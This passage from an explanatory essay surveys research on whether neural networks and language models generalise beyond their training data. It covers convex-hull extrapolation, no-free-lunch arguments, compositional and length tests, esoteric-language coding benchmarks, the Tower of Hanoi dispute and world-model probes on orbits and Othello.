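| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

With all 512 numbers, practically none would be inside. The paper concludes that the models in use are extrapolating, and that whether a model extrapolates in this sense is a poor guide to how well it will perform.

By this definition, the claim that networks only interpolate is false. But the result does not show that networks can handle unfamiliar tasks, because the test images were new examples from the same distribution, the easiest kind in the first table. An ordinary handwritten 7 and a photograph of a giraffe are both outside the hull of MNIST, so being outside the hull does not mean that an input is unfamiliar.

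A test image's distance from the convex hull of the training set is more informative than whether it lies outside the hull. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) compares the CIFAR-10 images with copies whose pixels have been shuffled. The original and shuffled test images both lie outside the hulls of their respective training sets, but the originals are much closer.

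Whether a point is inside the hull also depends on the coordinates. For example, suppose two training points lie on a circle at 0° and 90°, and a test point lies at 45°. If the only coordinate is the angle, the test point is halfway between the training points, so it is inside their hull. If the coordinates are horizontal and vertical position, the hull is the straight line segment joining the training points, and the test point is outside it.

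Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, used this idea to reply to Balestriero and colleagues. He trained small networks to classify MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, then compressed the 128 numbers in each network's last hidden layer. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to keep nearly all the accuracy. In these compressed coordinates, the vast majority of test images were inside the hull. Being close to training examples made a correct answer more likely, and it mattered more than being inside the hull.

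A weaker version of the slogan therefore holds, at least for small image classifiers. They do best near their training data, with distance measured in coordinates they learned themselves. This is less of a limitation than it sounds, because learned coordinates can place two cases close together even when they look different. How far a network can generalize beyond its training data then depends largely on whether it has learned the right coordinates.

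### The Novelty Horizon

The convex hull reappeared in November 2026 in a proposed limit on what language models can do. According to Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon*, a task is beyond a model's Novelty Horizon, and the model cannot reliably do it, if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. The task requires an output outside the convex hull of the support of the training data.
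2. It requires causal reasoning that the statistical patterns in the training data do not capture.
3. It depends on information that first became available after the training data ends.

The first condition has the problem that Balestriero and colleagues identified, though Kimuya and colleagues do not cite them. Suppose one represents a text by recording, for each position and each word in the dictionary, whether that word is in that position. Every text is then a corner of a high-dimensional cube. No corner of a cube is a weighted average of the others, so every text not in the training data is outside the hull. A summary of a new article would therefore be beyond the horizon, but Kimuya and colleagues list summarising the literature among the tasks that people can safely delegate to a model.

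Kimuya and colleagues allow other coordinates, such as the numbers that a model uses internally to represent words. In well-chosen coordinates, the condition might distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, but applying it would require choosing the coordinates and calculating the hull, and they do neither. Instead, they argue in words that no mixture of textbook examples about resistors, diodes and noise could reproduce the experiment they chose.

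For that experiment, Kimuya and colleagues asked a GPT-5.2-class model, which is older than GPT-6 Astra, to write programs that simulate measurements of an electrical short circuit. In the real circuit, diodes limited the voltage. The model wrote one program from a basic description and another after receiving the full experimental procedure. The researchers then compared the simulated data with real measurements.

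Resistance in the simulated data matched voltage divided by current to within about 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, compared with about 0.006 ohms in the real data. The paper emphasises this match and calls it physically impossible for independent measurements, but the prompts asked for the resistance to be computed, so a close match is expected. The voltages are more convincing evidence of failure, because the program written with the full procedure kept every voltage below 0.3 volts, while every real measurement was 0.3 volts or higher.

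Even this failure provides little evidence about the convex hull. Kimuya and colleagues argue that the task meets all three conditions, so the experiment cannot show which of them, if any, caused the errors. They also did not ask any engineers to write the same simulation from the same instructions.

The third condition is reasonable for facts that nobody could have worked out in advance, such as an election result, but much less so for mathematics, where a theorem that nobody has yet proved can follow from axioms already in textbooks.

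### Every learner extrapolates by some rule

Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 8, most people would say 16, because each number is double the last. The formula n² − n + 2 also gives 2, 4 and 8 for n = 1, 2 and 3, but its next value is 14. Both rules fit the three numbers equally well. A learner that gives any answer has gone beyond the data, and it can only do so by favouring some rules over others, a preference known as its inductive bias. A model that people say cannot extrapolate is therefore usually extrapolating by a different rule from the one they had in mind.

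David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem (1996) makes the need for such a bias precise. Suppose every case has one of two labels. Of all the possible ways to label the cases a learner has not seen, half give any particular case one label and half give it the other. Averaged over all these labellings, every learner, whether a neural network or a person, is therefore right 50% of the time, the same as random guessing. The average is worse with more labels. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the average error with *k* labels as (k − 1) ÷ k, which is 90% for ten labels.

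Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, show how a bias toward simple functions helps networks go beyond their training data. They used functions that return yes or no for each of the 128 possible strings of seven binary digits, and trained networks on the correct answers for 64 of those strings. About 18 billion billion functions (2⁶⁴) agree with those 64 answers, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance on the other 64 strings. The networks did much better when the true function was simple, meaning that its list of 128 answers was highly compressible, but they did poorly when it was complex.

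Mingard and colleagues then changed the spread of the networks' random starting weights, which weakened the preference for simple functions. The altered networks still got all 64 training answers right, but they made considerably more mistakes on new inputs when the true function was simple. Two networks can therefore fit the same data perfectly and differ greatly in how well they generalise.

The theorem does not show that general-purpose learning is impossible, although it is sometimes taken to. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible set of labels, and almost all of these have no pattern to learn. For example, fewer than one in 500,000 strings of binary digits can be shortened by 20 digits or more. Real datasets are usually far more compressible, and neural networks seem to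 be biased towards such data. Goldblum and colleagues found that GPT-3 assigned higher probabilities to simpler number sequences, and so did untrained language models with random weights. They also found that networks designed for images could learn from tables of data on subjects such as airline delays.

The theorem therefore does not support the second premise. It applies to people as much as to generative models, and it concerns an average over all conceivable problems, most of which nobody would want to solve. Goldblum and colleagues also distinguish the theorem from failure on out-of-distribution test cases.

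A preference for simplicity does not guarantee that a model will learn the intended rule. If every answer in the training data is four letters long, "write four letters" may be a simpler rule than "write as many letters as the question has". A model that learned the first rule would get every training example right but every five-letter question wrong. Finding out which rule a model has learned requires testing it on cases where the rules give different answers.

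### What the distance between distributions guarantees

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) give a formula for how much worse a model can do when the test distribution differs from the training distribution. They measure the difference by the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of cases. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no cases in common. If 10% of the addition problems in training and 20% of those in the test are in French, and nothing else differs, the distance is 0.1.

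The bound is:

test error ≤ training error + 2B × distance + sampling term

B is the largest possible error on a single case. The sampling term, B√(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n), allows for luck in which examples the developer collected, where *n* is the number of examples and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Strictly, the "training error" must be measured on examples that the model did not train on. Otherwise a model could get zero error by memorising its examples, and the formula would wrongly guarantee that it did well on new ones.

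If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, then B = 1. Suppose the model gets 2% of 100,000 such examples wrong, and let δ be 5%. The sampling term is then about 0.004.

| Distance | Calculation | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 + 0.2 + 0.004 = 0.224 | At most about 22% wrong |
| 1 | 0.02 + 2 + 0.004 = 2.024 | At most 202% wrong, so no guarantee |

The factor of 2 is unnecessary here because errors lie between 0 and B. Without it, the limits would be about 12% and 102%, so the limit at a distance of 1 would still guarantee nothing.

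A model can still succeed where the bound gives no guarantee. Suppose two models train on additions of numbers below 1,000 and then face only numbers above 1,000, so the distance is 1. A model that has learned to add digit by digit and carry could get every answer right, while one that has memorised a table of sums will get almost every answer wrong. The bound is the same for both, because it depends only on the distance and the error on familiar cases.

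Total variation distance also ignores how similar the cases are. If no question in the training data ends with a space, adding one to every test question makes the distance 1, though hardly anyone would call the result a new kind of task. Zhao and colleagues describe the theorem as a theoretical foundation for their view that step-by-step reasoning breaks down as the test moves away from the training data. But the theorem is equally compatible with models that generalise perfectly, so the evidence has to come from their experiments, in which small models failed on new combinations and lengths.

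### Secret training data

Applying any of these definitions to a commercial model requires knowing what it was trained on, which people outside the company usually can't check. Voigt and colleagues note that developers often keep the data secret even when they release a model's weights. They argue that without the data, it is impossible to measure how far a test case is from it. An impressive answer may be a lightly edited copy of something in the training data, and a task that looks unusual may have appeared there thousands of times. Voigt and colleagues cite earlier work that found severe contamination in HumanEval and MBPP, two widely used programming tests.

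Researchers can avoid the problem by training their own models on data they control, as Voigt and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues did. This lets researchers know exactly what is new to the model, but these models are usually much smaller than commercial ones and trained on much narrower data, so the results may not carry over.

Another option is to test commercial models on problems published after their training data ends. This rules out copying the published solution, but the problems may still be of a familiar kind, as with private test questions. Even with a complete copy of the pretraining text, an outsider could not tell whether a problem was unfamiliar to a model without also seeing the successful attempts it trained on in reinforcement learning.

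## Tests with new combinations, lengths and formats

Zhao and colleagues used an artificial setting called DataAlchemy to test the argument's second premise, that models fail outside their training distribution. They trained most of their models from scratch on simple problems about strings of letters.

### Two operations on strings of letters

A DataAlchemy problem consists of a string of letters and the names of the operations to perform on it. A rotation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. A shift moves the first letter to the end. To rotate APPLE and then shift it, the model should write NCCYR as a worked step, then CCYRN as the answer.

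The models got 100% of the problems exactly right when Zhao and colleagues tested them on the pairs of operations used in training, but a much lower share on a pair left out of training.

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Worked step correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | Rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
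| Rotate–shift | Shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| Shift–rotate | Rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |

In the first row, every training problem that began with a shift continued with a rotation. The data therefore fit two rules equally well: "follow the second instruction" and "after a shift, rotate". Asked to shift APPLE twice, a model that had learned the second rule would correctly write PPLEA, then rotate it and answer CCYRN instead of PLEAP. Zhao and colleagues describe this as falling back on the most similar pattern in the training data.

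The score of 0.01% supports this explanation. Among four-letter strings, which the paper uses in most of its examples, a rotation and a shift give the same result for only 26 strings, such as ANAN, or 0.006% of the total. A model that always did the wrong operation would therefore score about 0.01%. The models seem to have learned the wrong rule and followed it consistently.

The last two rows show the reverse pattern, with wrong worked steps but right answers. The models performed the operations in the order they had practised, but rotating and shifting give the same result in either order. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model followed the method in the question.

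Two other tests also produced scores of 0%, but they are less informative because the training data contained only one operation and the test included the other. Nothing in the training data showed what the new operation's name meant, so a person with the same examples could only have guessed. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues replaced the rotation with an operation that reverses the string, and the models got 7% to 9% of problems with an unseen pair completely right. Part of this is luck, since shifting and reversing give the same result for about 4% of four-letter strings.

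Performance on the missing combination recovered quickly when it made up only about 15 in every 100,000 of the examples used for further training. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the models depend on having seen similar patterns. But so few examples are very unlikely to have taught the models a new skill. The models could probably already do both operations and needed only enough evidence to reject the wrong rule.

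### Longer strings and altered formats

Zhao and colleagues also trained models only on four-letter strings and tested them on strings of two to six letters. The models failed even on strings of three and five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to match the length in their training data. Models trained on problems with a fixed number of operations also failed when that number changed.

To test changes of format, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced parts of the problem. Insertions hurt performance the most, and changes to the letters or the names of the operations had more effect than changes elsewhere. Some of these edits were in effect changes of length. For example, deleting a letter from a four-letter string leaves a three-letter problem, which the models could not solve anyway.

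One proposed cause of failure on longer strings is how a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, tracks the order of tokens. It receives a numerical signal for each token's position. If no training string has more than four letters, the network has had no training in using the signal for a fifth. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the models also failed on shorter strings, whose positions had all appeared in training. A learned tendency to write four letters explains both failures.

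Better position signals help in some cases. Zhao and colleagues cite work in which models learned to add longer numbers than those in their training data once the position signals reflected the structure of arithmetic, for instance by giving digits with the same place value the same position. Voigt and colleagues cite a theoretical explanation in which a transformer generalises to longer inputs when a method that works at any length is simpler to represent than a shortcut tied to particular positions.

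External memory can also help. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) gave models a memory tool and trained them on small problems. Recurrent models, which update a fixed-size summary as they process a sequence, could then work through networks of 1,000 linked calculations. They generalised less far on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle whose solution doubles in length with each added disk.

Errors also build up over steps. Zhao and colleagues model the chance of success as a starting probability multiplied by a factor below 1 for each new letter, operation or combination. If each new element halved the chance, three would reduce it to an eighth of its starting value. The formula describes a steady decline, although they present it as a threshold beyond which reasoning fails. The threshold in their proof is never above zero. The formula also assumes that the new elements cause failures independently.

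### More varied training data

Voigt and colleagues tested a wider range of problems. They listed about seven million short programs, each a formula with up to six operations such as addition, multiplication and sine. A model received 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs and had to write a program that reproduced them. The researchers trained separate models on a million programs each, selected for variety in what the programs do, in how they are written, or both. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on its first attempt.

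| Variety in the training set | Test varied in both | Test varied in behaviour | Test varied in structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Structure | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |
| Both | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |

The model trained on varied behaviour did best on the behaviour test, but its score fell to about 10% on the others. The model trained on both kinds of variety scored about 19% on all three tests, and did slightly better on the test of varied structure than the model trained for that test. More varied data therefore nearly doubled performance outside the training distribution but lowered the score on the behaviour test.

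Voigt and colleagues then tested the models on programs entirely outside the region that the training data covered. When the programs had new behaviour, the models scored 13.1% both inside and outside the region. When the programs had new structures, the score fell from 18.8% to 13.0%, a relative loss of about 30%. The models could combine familiar pieces of code to produce unfamiliar behaviour, but were worse at writing code with an unfamiliar structure. Part of this loss may be because programs with unusual structures are harder to write, even for a model trained on similar ones.

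Larger models did better in every test, but each equal gain required multiplying the computing power. If ten times the computing power added three percentage points, another three would take a hundred times the original amount. The performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar structures also widened with scale. On tests outside a model's training distribution, the problems it solved were on average closer to its training examples than those it failed. Voigt and colleagues interpret this as a form of "fuzzy" retrieval. However, their largest model had only eight layers, and none of the models wrote out intermediate steps before answering, so the results may not apply to current reasoning models.

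### Obscure programming languages

The 2025 position paper found that language models struggled with simple tasks in unfamiliar programming languages. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested this more thoroughly with 80 problems in five obscure languages. Brainfuck has eight commands for moving along a row of memory cells and changing their contents. Befunge-98 programs are laid out on a grid and can run in several directions. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, Unlambda builds everything from a few basic functions, and Shakespeare programs resemble plays. GitHub, a website for sharing code, had 684,596 projects tagged as Python, but only 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare.

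The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the obscure languages, no model scored above 11.2%, even though the prompt included full documentation, and none solved a problem above the easiest of the four difficulty levels. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 usually wrote code that ran but did the wrong thing. In the other obscure languages, most of its programs were invalid.

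Within months, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reached a different conclusion. It gave models a persistent workspace where they could save files, run programs without limit, and submit up to three answers to hidden tests. It reused the earlier study's problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because it ran too slowly. Both studies tested GPT-5.4.

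| Language | One response | Up to five rounds of feedback | Full workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

The best models often wrote a Python program to generate code in the obscure language rather than writing it by hand. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, first wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program that failed. It then wrote a Python generator, which produced a 24,500-byte program that passed every test. A generator can name memory cells and reuse working pieces of code, whereas anyone editing raw Brainfuck has to keep track of every cell.

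When Sharma and colleagues prohibited generators, GPT-5.4's score on Brainfuck fell from 79 problems out of 80 to 29, and Opus 4.6's fell from 64 to 27. GPT-5.4's reduced score of 36% was still six times its best in the earlier study. The workspace therefore helped both by letting the model test its code repeatedly and by letting it turn an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. An experienced programmer who needed a long Brainfuck program would probably write a generator too.

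Some models could not make use of the workspace. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, averaged 11%, and Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 averaged 25%. Describing the generator strategy in words barely helped the weaker models. When the researchers instead supplied a library of working helper code, with no solved problems in it, Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 Brainfuck problems to 64, but Haiku went only from 4 to 7, apparently because it could not combine the parts.

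These languages are rare rather than new, and Sharma and colleagues do not claim that they are strictly outside the training distribution. *CFLBENCH* (Rustagi, Sohn and colleagues) avoids this problem by using 19 small invented languages that look alike but have different rules for which instruction runs next. GPT-5.2, an older model than GPT-5.4, solved 94.7% of the tasks that can be worked out from examples, but only 60.5% of those designed to reward running its own experiments. Claude Opus 4.5 fell further, from 94.7% to 42.1%. These models could learn new rules from a few examples, but were much worse at choosing experiments to discover them.

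Newer models have done well in another unusual language. In the video game TIS-100, players program twelve linked processors, each holding at most fifteen lines of code. Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026) gave 16 models the game and its manual, with 10 to 45 minutes for each of 55 puzzles. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra solved all 55. Together, the models found 133 solutions for which no known human solution was at least as good on speed, number of processors and number of instructions all at once. Human players had been improving their own solutions for a decade, and they improved on most of the new ones within days.

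The game is old enough that solutions may have appeared in the training data, which makes the perfect scores less impressive. But copying cannot explain solutions that were better than the existing ones. Efficient programs in a strange language are the kind of result that the second premise rules out for generative models.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Researchers have also tested large models on problems of different lengths. In *GSM-Symbolic*, irrelevant changes to school mathematics problems lowered the scores of the models of the time. Zhao and colleagues cite it as an early example of research on fragile reasoning. In the most widely discussed study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles that they could make gradually harder.

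In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks. They also wrote less reasoning as they approached the point of failure, despite having tokens to spare. Giving the models the solution method did not help, according to Dubach in *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*.

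Critics objected that the models had reached their output limits. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked several of the models for a short program that would print the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. The models were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. The comment became widely known, but according to The Decoder, its author, Alex Lawsen, later described it as a joke filled with errors.

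Output limits are a poor explanation for the failures on smaller puzzles. With eight disks, which require 255 moves, the first mistake typically came at about move 40. The Apple researchers also removed puzzles with more than 12 disks to address the concern. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the task with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models, and none of them reached its output limit. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of an early mistake by a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on seven disks. After 22 correct moves, it made an illegal move with the fifth-smallest disk, although the shortest solution moves the smallest disk on every odd-numbered move. It presented its solution as complete after 63 moves, but the puzzle takes at least 127.

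The objection about another puzzle, River Crossing, was correct. In this puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat. With more than five pairs, the boat in the study was too small to allow a solution, but the researchers still marked the models as failing. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirmed that the test included impossible puzzles. The River Crossing results for those larger puzzles are therefore invalid, but the Tower of Hanoi results are unaffected.

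The meaning of the Tower of Hanoi results is less clear. Many textbooks give the method, so the test mainly measures whether a model can carry out a familiar procedure over many steps without error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) points out that an error rate of one in 1,000 steps, excellent on most tests, makes failure almost certain on a long enough task. If errors are independent, the chance of a perfect solution is (1 − error rate) raised to the power of the number of moves.

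| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error at 1 in 1,000 | Chance of no error at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 0% | about 0% |

A constant error rate can therefore cause a steep fall in accuracy. At one error in 40 moves, a model's chance of success would fall from 46% with five disks to 0.2% with eight, without any change in how it reasons. The drop in the amount of reasoning is better evidence of such a change, though it could mean that the models stopped writing out every move when a solution took hundreds.

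Changing how the model works through the puzzle can reduce the error rate. *LEAD* (2026) describes a method in which the model sees only the current position, writes one move and the resulting position, and then starts afresh, so a long history of earlier moves cannot confuse it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reports a system that completed more than a million steps, the length of the 20-disk puzzle, without an error. Models on their own may still have trouble with long solutions. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such limits in a study that tested models including GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles.

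### From small models to large ones

In DataAlchemy, making the models larger did not help. Zhao and colleagues found similar failures in models with between 62,000 and three billion weights, and in two existing models with 8 billion and 14 billion weights after further training on DataAlchemy problems. But when the data fit two rules, making a network larger adds no information about which one is intended. The same ambiguity applied to the existing models because they also learned what the operation names meant from the same narrow set of examples.

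More varied combinations would remove much of that ambiguity. Two operations make four ordered pairs, and leaving out shift–shift leaves only one pair that begins with a shift. Twenty operations make 400 pairs, and leaving out shift–shift leaves 19 that begin with a shift, each with a different second operation. The rule "after a shift, rotate" would then fit only one of the 19, while "do whatever the second instruction names" would fit them all. Zhao and colleagues did not test this, but it is consistent with the finding by Voigt and colleagues that variety matters. Commercial models are trained on an enormous number of combinations, so they are probably closer to the case with 20 operations.

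Worked steps can also help if they show the model what it was missing. Zhao and colleagues cite studies in which such steps let models solve problems with more stages than those in training, and others in which more detailed steps improved results on unfamiliar cases. In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, Kumar and Cohen (2026) asked DeepSeek V3 to plan routes between two rooms on an 8-by-8 grid. Given only instructions, it never reached the goal without breaking a rule, for example by walking through a wall. Adding 20,000 characters of complete solutions raised its success rate to only 9%.

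Kumar and Cohen then found the first mistake in each of the model's attempts at 60 practice problems and added a correction for that step to the prompt. These corrections, about 2,000 characters in total, raised success on new problems to 89%. The model's weights did not change, so it must have been able to follow the rules once it had the right examples. As in DataAlchemy, a small amount of well-chosen evidence corrected a failure that had looked fundamental.

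We therefore can't infer much about current systems from the failure rates of small models, but some of the causes still apply. Large models still make mistakes when they write directly in an unfamiliar language, and small errors still ruin long tasks unless they are caught. The second premise is fairly accurate for a small predictor with narrow training data, but it is false as a general claim about the best systems of 2026. Those systems can often handle new combinations by testing their work and by converting an unfamiliar problem into one they already know how to solve.

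## Accurate prediction without the underlying law

The models in DataAlchemy failed as soon as they were given an unfamiliar combination. A model can also predict new cases almost perfectly without learning the rule behind them, and then what it has learned may not carry over to other questions. The standard example is planetary motion.

In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His laws predicted the positions of planets accurately, but they covered little else. Isaac Newton's law of gravity, published in 1687, gives the force between any two bodies:

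F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Together with Newton's laws of motion, the law explains Kepler's ellipses and also predicts things that Kepler's laws cannot, such as how fast a dropped apple falls. Kepler's laws and Newton's predict where Mars will be next month about equally well. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, the researcher Keyon Vafa describes Newton's contribution as "ideas that were able to generalize to new tasks". In AI research, a world model is an internal representation of how some domain works, which a system can use to predict and plan.

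### The orbit experiment

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits to see whether it would learn Newton's law. Each simulated solar system had one star and up to ten planets, with varying masses and orbits. The researchers recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months and converted each coordinate into one of 7,000 tokens. The training set contained 10 million sequences, totaling 20 billion tokens.

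The model accurately predicted orbits in solar systems that were not in its training data. Compared with a forecast that each planet stays where it is, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to predict forces. They first used the planets of our solar system and supplied the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. Next, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems, each with one star and one planet. To make this easier, they supplied the true force at two points even in the test systems. Within a system, the force varies only with distance (at twice the distance, it is a quarter as strong), so a model that applied Newton's law could have calculated the rest.

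The researchers used symbolic regression on five samples of the model's predictions to find out what law the predictions followed. This method searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers.

| Sample | Formula fitted to the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 ÷ sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) ÷ (1 ÷ r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 ÷ m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1 ÷ m₁) |
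| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three of them leave out distance. As a check, the researchers applied the same procedure to a simple program that had the true masses, positions and velocities. The program based each prediction on the two most similar examples, and symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from all five of its samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. However, the five samples were random draws from the same set of test cases, so they did not differ systematically. The transformer clearly failed to learn Newton's law, but the formulas probably differ because its predictions followed no simple law and the search found a different poor fit each time.

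A later press report probably gives the wrong year for the orbit study and is not evidence of a replication. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, writes that in July 2026 Sendhil Mullainathan, the study's senior researcher, and his colleagues gave a model several virtual planetary systems, and that it produced a different wrong law of gravity for each. This description matches the original study, which came out in July 2025.

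### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of the quantities that depend on a solar system's state (its masses, positions and velocities), so Vafa and colleagues designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. The probe is based on the idea that how a model extrapolates from a few examples shows which rules it tends to apply.

The board game Othello provides a simple case. The state is the arrangement of pieces on the board, and different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a model on 100 labelled sequences. They then recorded its predictions for other sequences, and repeated the process with 100 different sets of labels. A model that extrapolates from the board should meet two conditions:

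1. **Same state, same prediction.** Two sequences that lead to the same board should always get the same label.
2. **Different state, different prediction.** Two sequences that lead to different boards should often get different labels.

On each condition, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 means the predictions are uninformative. Both conditions are necessary, because a model that always output 1 would score perfectly on the first and zero on the second.

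Vafa and colleagues used this test on networks they had trained to predict moves in 20 million Othello games. They also used it on networks trained on a "lattice", a line of up to five positions along which an agent steps left, steps right or stays put. The table gives results for three of the five types of network they tested, and its lattice results are for five positions.

| Network | Lattice: same state | Lattice: different state | Othello: same state | Othello: different state |
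|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (an older recurrent design) | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 (a newer alternative to the transformer) | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The networks scored well on lattices with few positions, but their scores fell as the number of positions grew. In Othello, every score was well below 1, even though each network's top prediction was a legal move more than 99% of the time. The top predictions were always legal in the lattice too, but that means little, since staying put is legal at every position.

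The networks seem to have grouped boards partly by which moves were legal. Two different Othello boards can allow exactly the same moves, and telling them apart is less useful to a network that only has to predict moves. The transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different ones. A network fine-tuned to reconstruct the whole board often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

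For the orbit model, where states vary continuously, the researchers checked whether similar states led to similar predictions. The model often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

In the same study, the researchers also fine-tuned the Othello networks to judge which player had more pieces. The transformer that had trained on moves got 95.6% right, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights, so learning to predict moves had helped it considerably with a new question about the board. Yet on the probe it did no better than the untrained transformer at treating identical boards alike, and worse at distinguishing different boards (0.62 against 0.84). A low score on the probe therefore does not rule out useful transfer. Random labels may be a particularly hard test, because they are unrelated to any feature of the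 board that matters in play.

### World models inside networks

Other researchers have looked for world models in a network's internal activity. They usually train a linear probe, which predicts a quantity, such as the colour of the piece on a board square, from a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. Several studies have recovered Othello board positions from networks trained only on lists of moves. Researchers have also found a rough map of the world inside a language model.

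A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Suppose a network stores a planet's horizontal and vertical positions. A flexible enough probe could calculate the distance and then the force from these, even if the network never does. Vafa and colleagues add that several descriptions of a state may be readable from the same network, and that a probe cannot show which one the network uses.

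Changing a network's internal state gives stronger evidence about whether the network uses it. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues altered the board represented inside an Othello network, and its predicted moves changed to suit the new board. This suggests that the network used the board to choose moves. It could still fail to use the board when learning a new task, and the inductive bias probe measures whether it does.

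Two studies from 2026 revisited the orbit experiment. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attributed part of the failure to representing each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens. A network starts training with no information that token 3,500 is next to token 3,501. The original model had learned only a rough map of space, which would make it hard to calculate distances, let alone forces. The researchers trained new models on coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise during training so that small errors would not build up, and varied how many past positions the models were given.

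Newton's laws allow a prediction from the last two positions, provided that the time step is short:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

When a model was given only two positions, a linear probe recovered the gravitational force almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999 (1 is a perfect fit). When it was given 100, the R² for force fell to about 0.9, but the probe recovered the dimensions of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly. The same kind of network therefore seemed to learn something like Newton's method or something like Kepler's, depending on how many past positions it was given. The Kepler-like model made more accurate long-range predictions, so training for accuracy alone would have favoured it.

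The task was easier than the original in one important way, because every orbit had the same sun. The stars in the original data varied, and a model would need at least three positions, rather than two, to work out how strongly an unfamiliar star pulls on a planet. Liu and colleagues only speculate that their Newton-like model would cope better with situations unlike its training data.

*AI离“理解万物”还有多远？* (衡宇, 2026) describes another model, JEPA-Anything, from which researchers recovered the relation between a planet's orbital frequency and the size of its orbit. They found an exponent of −1.4991, close to the −1.5 in Kepler's third law. Vafa and colleagues cite a network that did recover Newton's law of gravity from orbits, but its designers had built in his laws of motion.

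Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning damaged knowledge the orbit model already had. They repeated the experiment and tested the model on 50 sets of orbits outside its training range. With the model's weights frozen, a linear probe's predictions correlated with the true force at 0.91. After full fine-tuning, the model's own predictions correlated at only 0.05. The same kind of probe applied to the raw data reached 0.45, so the network had made the force easier to extract.

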